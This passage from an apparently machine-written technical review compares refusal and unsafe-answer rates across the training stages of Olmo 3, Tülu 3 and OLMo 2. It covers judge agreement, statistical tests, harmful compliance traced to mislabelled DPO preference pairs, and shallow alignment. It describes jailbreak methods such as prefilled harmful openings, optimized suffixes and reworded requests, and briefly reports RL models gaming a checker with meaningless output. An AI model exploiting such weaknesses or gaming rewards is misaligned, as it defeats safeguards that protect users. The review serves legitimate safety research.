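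Responses labelled as fulfilment also vary widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) scored the toxicity of responses to requests for hate speech. When asked for insults to use against a relative, one model offered only a gloomy remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge labelled this as fulfilment, as it did another model's list of abuse.

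Finer labels can make judges less consistent. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), judges from two model families agreed much more on borderline responses with two categories than with three. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that finer distinctions are workable. Their two human annotators agreed on the action and the reason in all 100 validation examples, and their judge model matched the human label for the action in 95.

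### Seeds, temperature and unfinished answers

Training the same model twice on the same data can give two different refusal rates. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly data without safety questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training, and tested every model after each of five passes through the data. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly fulfilled 73 percent of SORRY-Bench requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Longer training raised the average fulfillment rate or left it about the same.

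Fraser and colleagues interpret the overall rise in fulfilment as a loss of safety. They describe the starting models as instruction-tuned, but the releases they name are base models. Since the SORRY-Bench judge counts incoherent responses as refusals, part of the rise may come from models learning to answer coherently. One of their experiments fits this explanation, since fine-tuning Llama on its own answers raised the rate far less than fine-tuning it on answers from the original datasets.

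Differences between pretraining runs can also affect the comparison. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same SFT and DPO training, with two seeds each. The seed used in this later training explained about 19 percent of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse deceptively worded requests. Models from the same base failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. A comparison of stages should therefore follow one base model through training where possible.

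Sampling adds variation even when the weights are fixed. The temperature $T$ controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, by making the probability of each token proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. Sampling at a temperature near zero is almost the same as greedy decoding, so a small shift in probability can make the refusal rate jump, while at higher temperatures the rate changes more gradually. Fraser and colleagues found higher average fulfilment at 0.7 than at 0 for the Llama models and no clear effect for Mistral. Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate of the Olmo 3 Instruct SFT checkpoint stayed broadly stable up to 1.0 and then rose moderately, before the output broke down.

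Greedy decoding does not guarantee a repeatable result. Latif and colleagues ran two greedy tests of the same models with matching recorded settings. One fine-tuned model was 3.0 points less safe than its starting model in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other. The team therefore based its main results for those models on eight sampled responses per prompt.

Length limits can also make a model look safer than it is. On AILuminate, the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 prompts, and 140 of those answers (18.3 percent) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7 percent. Limits often differ between training stages. Latif and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for Olmo 3 Instruct models, 4,096 for RL-Zero and 12,000 for reasoning models. Longer responses have more room to become harmful, and a short limit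 may cut them off before they do.

Visible reasoning can also change the final answer. Turning on the reasoning trace in Qwen3 models raised the unsafe rate of their final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, with no change to the weights. A comparison between an ordinary SFT model and a reasoning model can therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of writing out a trace. Scoring the trace and the answer together can miss harm. In 41 of VibeThinker-3B's 1,600 test responses, the judge labeled the final answer unsafe but the complete response safe.

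### A protocol for comparing stages

A fair comparison would follow one base model through its training and keep everything else as constant as possible.

1. Test every checkpoint in every format, including plain text, simple user and assistant labels, and the tuned model's chat template. Run each format with and without the same system prompt, and report the whole grid.
2. Use the same temperature and length limit throughout, with a limit long enough for nearly all answers to finish. Sample several responses to each prompt. Where the budget allows, repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.
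3. Label refusal and harmful help separately. Record incoherent and unfinished responses as their own categories, and note whether a refusal claims inability or objects to harm. For reasoning models, score the trace and the final answer separately.
4. Include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that a general tendency to refuse does not pass for better judgment.
5. Have people label a sample of responses from each checkpoint and format without knowing which is which. The judge's error rates may differ between stages, so estimate them for each stage and correct the results accordingly.
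6. Compare checkpoints prompt by prompt, and give an interval for the difference rather than a separate interval for each rate.

For the last step, let $\bar{h}_i^A$ and $\bar{h}_i^B$ be the shares of harmful responses that checkpoints A and B give to prompt $i$. The estimated difference over $n$ prompts is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{h}_i^A - \bar{h}_i^B\right)$$

To get an interval, researchers can repeatedly resample whole prompts, keep all responses to each prompt together, and take the middle 95 percent of the resulting differences. With $K$ independent responses per prompt from each checkpoint, the variance of the estimate is approximately

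$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true difference across prompts, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of a single response to a given prompt. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 0.02 and each $\sigma^2$ is 0.08. On 440 prompts, the margin of error is about ±4.0 percentage points with one response per prompt, ±1.9 with eight and ±1.6 with twenty. Beyond about eight responses per prompt, adding prompts would reduce the margin of error more than sampling more responses to the same prompts.

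## Results from the same model families at every stage

The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from several training stages for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and its successor, Olmo 3. In Olmo 3, the unsafe rate drops steeply at SFT, then rises or falls by a few points at later stages. DPO, which the third view treats as the decisive stage, makes harmful answers more common in both main branches of Olmo 3. It also lowers Tülu 3's safety score at every size and creates a new weakness in OLMo 2. Retraining experiments on OLMo 2 traced that weakness to particular preference pairs, so the data matter at least as much as the method.

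### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Latif and colleagues gave each prompt once to all twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, using greedy decoding, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label each final answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of answers labeled unsafe for the base model and the two main branches. The SORRY-Bench rates cover 436 of the 440 prompts because of a loading error, and the AILuminate rates cover all 1,200.

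| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |

Because Instruct SFT continues from Think SFT, the unsafe rate fell in two steps. From the base model to Think SFT, it fell by about 30 points on SORRY-Bench and 22 on AILuminate. Instruct SFT lowered it by another 6 and 9 points, respectively. No later stage changed either rate by as much as 5 points.

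DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both prompt sets, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in the Think branch, by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 on AILuminate. In the Instruct branch, the rate fell by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench but rose by 0.9 on AILuminate. Ettinger and colleagues report that abilities such as mathematics and coding improved at each stage of Think training, but safety did not improve at every stage.

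With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate of harmful help also rose after DPO in both branches. In the Think branch, it went from 34.9 to 46.3 percent after DPO, then fell back to 34.6 percent after reinforcement learning. This judge's rates are far higher than Haiku's, but the changes are in the same direction with both judges.

These results support the view that SFT makes refusal dependable, at least for this family. They don't show that SFT taught the model to recognize harm, since the base model already refused many unsafe XSTest prompts in Wang and colleagues' tests. Part of the drop from base to SFT may also come from the switch from plain text to chat templates.

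The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95 percent interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). The reasoning trace may not explain the gap, because the branches also differ in their training data, number of SFT rounds and maximum answer length. Latif and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about reasoning from the gap.

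Instruct SFT's rates are close to those of the three commercial models in the same audit, which ranged from 3.4 to 5.5 percent on SORRY-Bench and from 2.5 to 4.3 percent on AILuminate. But the small model's refusals may be less robust. Qwen2.5 1.5B, another small chat model, fulfilled 13.1 percent of the original SORRY-Bench requests, according to the benchmark's judge, and 91.5 percent when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 ways.

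Both prompt sets were public before Olmo 3 was released. If some of the prompts ended up in its training data, the model may refuse these wordings more often than new ones. Latif and colleagues did not check for this overlap.

### Which differences could be chance

On SORRY-Bench, 3.0 percent for Instruct SFT and 3.9 percent for Instruct RL correspond to about 13 and 17 unsafe answers out of 436. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in such small proportions. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

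$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives intervals of about 1.8 to 5.0 percent for Instruct SFT and 2.4 to 6.2 percent for Instruct RL, which mostly overlap. On AILuminate, the counts are about 58 and 118 out of 1,200, and the intervals of 3.8 to 6.2 percent and 8.3 to 11.6 percent do not overlap.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. An exact McNemar test uses this pairing by ignoring prompts on which the two checkpoints received the same label and checking whether the rest split more unevenly than expected from fair coin tosses.

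The counts are enough to settle both comparisons, even without knowing which prompts each model failed. On SORRY-Bench, Instruct RL gives four more unsafe answers than Instruct SFT. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the two models' labels differed on only four prompts. Even then, all four differences would go the same way by chance with probability 1/8, like four flips of a fair coin, which is far too often to rule out chance. Any further disagreements would have to split evenly between the two models, which would weaken the evidence.

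The final Instruct model is worse than its SFT checkpoint on AILuminate, failing on 118 prompts compared with 58. The evidence for a difference would be weakest if the two models had failed on entirely different prompts, but even then, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. SORRY-Bench gives no good evidence of a difference.

After DPO, unsafe answers on AILuminate rose in both branches by too much for chance to be a good explanation, regardless of which prompts got unsafe answers before and after. On SORRY-Bench, DPO added about 10 unsafe answers in the Instruct branch and 14 in the Think branch. Whether those increases are significant does depend on which prompts those were, but they deserve some weight because they are in the same direction as the clearer results.

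Repeating a test also changes the score. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint a second time with greedy decoding and got 3.9 percent on SORRY-Bench and 5.4 percent on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench score matches Instruct RL's, so rerunning one checkpoint changed the rate as much as two further stages of training appeared to. The AILuminate score was well below Instruct RL's 9.8 percent.

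None of these calculations covers variation between training runs with different random seeds.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so they help test whether reinforcement learning can produce refusals without examples from an earlier stage. The table gives the percentage of answers rated harmful by Haiku on both prompt sets and by SORRY-Bench's own judge.

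| Model | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | AILuminate, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

The five models share a base model and a general training method, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3 to 55.7 percent. Training on mathematics made little clear difference. The mathematics-trained model's Haiku rate was slightly below the base model's on SORRY-Bench and slightly above it on AILuminate.

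Latif and colleagues recorded an answer to every prompt for all twelve Olmo checkpoints, so missing answers did not shrink the denominators. But their audit counts an empty output as a recorded, safe answer, so the judge may not have had text to read for every prompt.

The instruction-following RL-Zero model has a SORRY-Bench rate close to Think SFT's. Training may have made it more likely to act as an assistant, bringing out refusals already present in the base model. The chat template could contribute to this, but the other RL-Zero models also had chat templates, and several remained much less safe.

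Less encouragingly, the model may be giving less meaningful answers. When Lambert and colleagues trained models on instructions with checkable constraints and only a weak KL penalty, in some runs the models learned to satisfy the checker without producing meaningful content. Olmo 3 uses no KL penalty. An answer without meaningful content would count as safe even though it isn't a refusal, so a refusal rate and a count of incoherent answers would be more informative than the unsafe rate alone.

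Haiku and SORRY-Bench's judge both rated the general model more harmful than the base model, but two other judges did not. In a separate analysis, Latif and colleagues compared Haiku with a GPT model and a Claude Opus model. Haiku rated the general model 67 percent unsafe and the base model 50 percent. GPT rated the general model 31 percent unsafe and the base model 33 percent, while Opus rated them 21 and 28 percent.

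Haiku often labelled an answer unsafe when the other two did not, for instance because it discussed a harmful topic at length or gave a borderline explanation. Training on general chat may produce more of these long discussions without more usable help. However, Opus declined to score some of the most sensitive answers, which Latif and colleagues left out. It is unclear whether general reinforcement learning made the model more harmful or only made its answers longer.

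The judges agree much more closely on the overall order of the checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. So their disagreement about the general model does little to weaken the evidence for the large difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoints.

### Tülu 3 at three sizes

The pattern after SFT also appears in Tülu 3, for which Lambert and colleagues report safety scores at three model sizes. The scores are based mostly on refusals, and higher is better.

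| Size | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO lowered the score by 5.9 points at 8B, 5.4 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B. RLVR, whose data contain no safety prompts, lowered it a little further at 8B and 70B and raised it slightly at 405B. These scores don't include the base models, so they can't show how much SFT improved safety.

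As safety fell, the models got much better at answering ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions, DPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 12.4 to 33.5 percent and the 70B model's from 26.3 to 49.6 percent. A developer could reasonably accept a small loss of safety for gains of this size, particularly since the final 8B model still scored about 10 points higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

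Refusal rates differ greatly between kinds of request, which the average doesn't show. Lambert and colleagues report the 8B model's refusal rates on HarmBench by category. From these percentages, we can estimate how many requests each checkpoint did not refuse.

| HarmBench category | Requests | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 54 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
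| General harm | 18 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 42 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Other illegal activities | 53 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copyright | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 5 | 18 | 17 |

Misinformation accounts for nearly all of the decline from SFT to the final model, while refusals in the "other illegal activities" category rose slightly. If the model had simply become less inclined to refuse, the decline should appear in more categories, although many had so few failures that small changes would be hard to detect.

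A response that isn't a refusal may be harmless. A model asked for an article supporting a false claim might write one that corrects it. WildGuard, the classifier behind the Tülu 3 safety score, could reasonably label that article as compliance. The HarmBench categories therefore show where refusals became less common, but not how much the model's harmful help increased.

These counts imply that the refusal rate on HarmBench as a whole fell from about 98 to 95 percent. The average across the 13 categories of WildGuardTest fell from 99.2 to 98.3 percent. Both drops are much smaller than the 7.6-point fall in the overall safety score. That score is a simple average of six benchmarks, so the other four must have fallen by about 10 points on average.

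Those four benchmarks include requests worded to get around a refusal. The final 8B model may therefore handle most HarmBench requests nearly as well as the SFT checkpoint but be less robust to disguised ones. The average score can't show this, because a 7.6-point fall could come from many small losses or a few large ones.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs in OLMo 2

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results show that safety scores changed after DPO, but not which preference pairs caused the change. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) addressed this question for OLMo 2 7B by identifying suspect pairs and repeating DPO without them.

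The SFT checkpoint almost never complied with the harmful requests in the test. After DPO, the model still refused plain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the request also contained a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, so testing only plain requests would not have revealed the problem. Across 120 requests with such an instruction, with 100 responses sampled for each, GPT-5-mini classified 7.63 percent of the DPO model's responses as harmful.

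OLMo 2's DPO data contain 378,341 preference pairs. Its developers sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o score each response against a rubric. They labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a randomly chosen one of the others as rejected.

To find the pairs responsible for the harmful compliance, Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by its effect on activations in the SFT checkpoint. For a prompt $p$ with preferred response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, they calculated

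$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{pair}} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}(p, r^+) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(p, r^-)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation vector over the tokens of the response. This vector approximates the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They built a second vector from 150 prompts that produced the new behaviour, by subtracting the activations for a harmless SFT response from those for a harmful DPO response and averaging the results. Pairs whose vectors pointed most nearly the same way as this average became the main suspects.

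In the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred response complied, and the rejected response refused. DPO was therefore optimizing its objective correctly, but on labels that favored the wrong response.

Xiao and Aranguri tested this explanation by either removing 30,000 pairs or switching their preferred and rejected responses, then repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen pairs. The table also shows over-refusal on XSTest and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

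| Training | Harmful responses | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | near 0 | 14.4 | 53.8 |
| Original DPO | 7.63 | 6.8 | 72.5 |
| DPO, random pairs removed | 6.67 | 8.8 | 72.0 |
| DPO, top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86 | 9.2 | 72.9 |
| DPO, random pairs switched | 4.96 | 10.8 | 68.5 |
| DPO, top-ranked pairs switched | 1.66 | 11.2 | 68.2 |

Removing the top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by roughly 63 percent, to 2.86 percent. Removing random pairs had a much smaller effect. Xiao and Aranguri tried removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs, and the resulting rates were between 6.67 and 8.18 percent. This range roughly shows how much retraining alone changes the rate, and 2.86 percent is far below it.

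Switching the top-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 78 percent, but the ranking accounts for only part of the reduction. Switching random pairs also lowered the rate, from 7.63 to 4.96 percent, and reduced mathematics accuracy by about as much as switching the top-ranked pairs did. Random switching gives DPO a less consistent signal, which might leave the model closer to its SFT checkpoint. Removing the top-ranked pairs therefore gives clearer evidence than switching them that they caused the behaviour.

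The original DPO stage also cut refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 14.4 to 6.8 percent, while making some harmful requests more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of paired shed requests, this would resemble a general shift towards answering. A model trained without the suspect pairs still refused fewer safe prompts than the SFT checkpoint, kept the gain in mathematics and gave far fewer harmful responses. DPO can thus preserve much of the improvement on harmless requests with less harmful compliance.

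Some simpler methods also found pairs worth removing. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking them by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one left 3.48 percent of responses harmful, compared with 5.13 percent for the activation method. The activation method did better when they removed 30,000 pairs.

The suspect pairs also came disproportionately from a few of the 20 response-writing models. Removing all data from four of these models lowered the harmful rate to between 1.17 and 3.28 percent, depending on how the four were chosen. This suggests that a developer can introduce a safety problem by including responses from a model that complies too readily, even if none of the data was collected to make the developer's own model comply.

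The experiment covers one model family and one kind of harmful compliance. The behaviour also appeared in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but the retraining results are for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its rate of 7.63 percent applies to requests with an added instruction, so it does not measure how often OLMo 2 gives unsafe responses in general.

### Why DPO has different effects

From SFT to the final checkpoint, Tülu 3's safety score fell by 7.6 points at 8B, 6.1 at 70B and 1.0 at 405B. Model size may have affected these drops, but the results can't separate its effect from those of the starting score and the preference data. The 405B model had the lowest score after SFT, the three final scores are within 3 points of one another, and the preference data differed across model sizes.

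The choice of benchmark also explains some of the variation. The Olmo 3 audit is stronger evidence than Tülu 3's scores that DPO increased harmful help, because it measured harmful help rather than refusals. But the size of the increase depended on the prompts. In the Instruct branch, harmful help rose by 2.3 points on SORRY-Bench and 4.1 on AILuminate.

The makeup of the training data is another likely reason for Tülu 3's decline. Precise instruction-following prompts make up about 3 percent of its SFT prompts and 20 percent of the DPO pool. GPT-4o did not rate answers for harmlessness, so a harmful answer that followed the instructions closely could have scored higher than a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri found this kind of mistake in OLMo 2, but their experiment does not show that it happened in Tülu 3.

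The same explanation fits Olmo 3 less well, because the preference pairs for its Think branch favoured Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful requests and Qwen3 8B to about a fifth. They did not test the 32B model, but if it is at least as safe as the 8B model, the preferred response to a harmful request should usually be the safer one.

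DPO could still increase help with harmful requests in at least two ways. When both Qwen3 models comply with a harmful request, DPO favors the more capable model's answer, which is probably also more useful to someone planning harm. Also, only about 6 percent of the DPO prompts in the Think branch concern safety, so the many pairs that favor better answers to ordinary requests might make the model more willing to answer in general. Retraining without the relevant pairs would test these conjectures directly.

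For the Instruct branch's DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues extended the same approach with multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage concise answers. A shorter answer to a harmful request might leave out a warning or a safer alternative, but it might also leave out harmful detail. The similar rise in both branches suggests that something they share matters, rather than the changes made only for Instruct.

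## Evidence that the change is concentrated in the first few tokens

Refusal rates and unsafe rates describe whole responses, so they cannot show which part of a response training changed. According to the shallow view, training mostly changes the beginning. Researchers came to this view from a broader claim about style that had little to do with safety.

### From style to opening tokens

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that the stages after pretraining mainly teach a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach it. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference tuning, and human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons.

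Safety was a minor part of the experiment. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and their answers declined at least part of the request and explained why. The resulting model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Ten prompts are too few to conclude much, since the 95 percent Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 31 to 83 percent.

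An online critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that the hypothesis is vague and that the evidence for it is thin, with no benchmark tests. The vagueness matters more for the question of depth. A format such as a numbered list can run through an entire response, so the hypothesis does not predict where in a response the change should appear.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 varied instructions with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave its base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted otherwise.

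For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent of the chat model's chosen tokens were in the base model's top three. Factual content was mostly at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were often stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they also included words common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models also became more similar later in the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token had an average rank better than five in the base model.

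The percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers would be. In a 300-token answer, about 23 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and any of them could change the direction of the answer. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If training raised the probability of a refusal opening from 35 to 99 percent, and that opening was the most likely one both before and after training, the position would count as unshifted.

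Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) turned this into a claim about safety in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Their claim is narrower than the one in *LIMA*, and neither implies the other. A model could learn only a style in fine-tuning and still refuse at any point in a response. It could also learn new facts in fine-tuning but refuse only at the start.

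Lin and colleagues questioned whether fine-tuning is necessary because the differences were so small, and found that a base model with a system prompt and three example answers could come close to tuned models. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern as a weakness, because a model that relies on its opening words to refuse has little else to keep it from complying if the answer starts differently.

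### Per-token KL divergence

To find where two models differ, researchers fix a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and compare the models' predictions at every position of that response. At position $k$, the per-token KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

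where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The value is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. Both models see the same preceding text $y_{<k}$, even if one of them would almost never have written it.

This example uses the request about the neighbour's shed and assumes that each response has two tokens, each either "decline" or "help". In the fixed response, both tokens are "help". The table gives invented probabilities in percent, with KL calculated using natural logarithms.

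| Position | Base: decline / help | Tuned: decline / help | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 20 / 80 | 98 / 2 | 1.48 |
| Second token, after a first token that helps | 10 / 90 | 15 / 85 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the measured change is in the first token, where the KL divergence is $0.98 \ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 \ln(0.02/0.80) = 1.48$. At the second token, it is $0.15 \ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 \ln(0.85/0.90) = 0.01$.

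The probability of the complete harmful response falls from $0.80 \times 0.90$, or 72 percent, to $0.02 \times 0.85$, or 1.7 percent. The model therefore looks very safe in an ordinary test, although it would usually keep helping once it had started. If more training made it switch to a refusal 95 percent of the time after a helpful first token, KL at the second position would rise to 1.99, but the probability of the complete harmful response would only drop from 1.7 to 0.1 percent. The unsafe rate in an ordinary test would therefore barely differ between a shallow model and a deep one.

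### Refusal openings and divergence by position

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat started 96.1 percent of its responses on HEx-PHI with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that Gemma 7B's chat version started 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

They then began the base models' responses with openings like these and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 rated each output from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs.

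| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions gave harmful outputs 0 and 2.1 percent of the time without any supplied opening. Supplying the longest apology as an opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the chat models on this test, without changing their weights.

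The experiment shows that changing only the opening would be enough to produce low unsafe rates, but not that developers' training works this way. It also covers only harmful requests. The Olmo 3 base model refused most safe XSTest prompts too when its answer began with an apology.

Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence between each chat model and its base model on a fixed set of harmful answers. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed wrote one answer for each HEx-PHI instruction. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

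Two other results fit this pattern. The chat models often continued harmful text that was already in an answer. When further fine-tuning on harmful examples made a chat model unsafe, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether limiting changes to the early tokens during fine-tuning would preserve refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarize dialogues, once normally and once with a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. The penalty was strong over the first five tokens and weak after that. Normal fine-tuning raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 percent, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it only to 3.2 percent. The quality of the summaries was nearly the same (51.7 and 50.1 on a standard measure of word overlap). For Gemma, normal fine-tuning on the same data raised the harmful rate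 only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, so the penalty had little increase to prevent.

The penalty experiment is useful because it intervenes on particular token positions, whereas the KL graphs only describe them. At least for Llama, the first few tokens strongly affect whether refusals survive further training.

### Training a model to recover from a harmful start

If shallow training leaves a model unable to turn back, training it to turn back should change its predictions later in the answer. Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training cases the refusal came at the start as usual. In the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. The combined objective was

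$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the part of the harmful answer placed before the refusal, and $k = 0$ means there is none. The second term uses ordinary instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$ that the chat model wrote before this training, to keep its other behaviour the same. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Meta has not released its full training process, so the team applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat rather than training a chat model from the base model.

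After the recovery training, the model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers than it had before. When an answer already contained harmful text, the original chat model went on to produce harmful output in 42 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the length of that text. After the training, the rate was below 5 percent at every length tested.

The model also became more robust to attacks that did not supply harmful text. Attacks that add optimized text to the request succeeded 18.4 percent of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5 percent, and attacks that vary the sampling settings succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, down from 54.9 percent. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. That comparison does not test for over-refusal, which seems the most likely drawback.

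These results compare the recovery-trained model with the original, so they combine the effect of the harmful beginnings with the effect of extra training on refusals. Comparing the recovery-trained model with one trained on the same refusals without the harmful beginnings would separate the two effects. Still, ordinary refusals alone seem unlikely to teach the model to stop so reliably in the middle of an answer.

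Recovery training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with unusual examples, so the SFT stage can change predictions well beyond the first few tokens, given suitable training data.

### Safety tokens in Qwen2.5

Newer work supports both the idea that the change is concentrated in a few positions and the idea that it is concentrated in a few words. These ideas are different but easy to confuse.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that, across 100 test samples, base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first 10 tokens. Adding a linear layer to the base model's output brought the divergence at those positions close to zero, so the early difference may be large but easy to learn.

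Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for words. They had Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answer harmful questions safely, then ran both it and its base model over those answers. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference in probability over all answers and positions:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\pi_{\text{Instruct}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

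They called the 50 tokens with the highest scores safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

The team tested the influence of these tokens by changing their probabilities at every step while the base model answered harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. They made the same changes to 50 random tokens as a control. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to harmful output.

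| Change to the base model's output | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Tokens made more likely | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Tokens blocked | 41.5 | 34.0 |

Making the safety tokens more likely nearly eliminated harmful output. This agrees with the experiment on refusal openings, where a small shift towards refusal words was also enough to make a base model stop complying.

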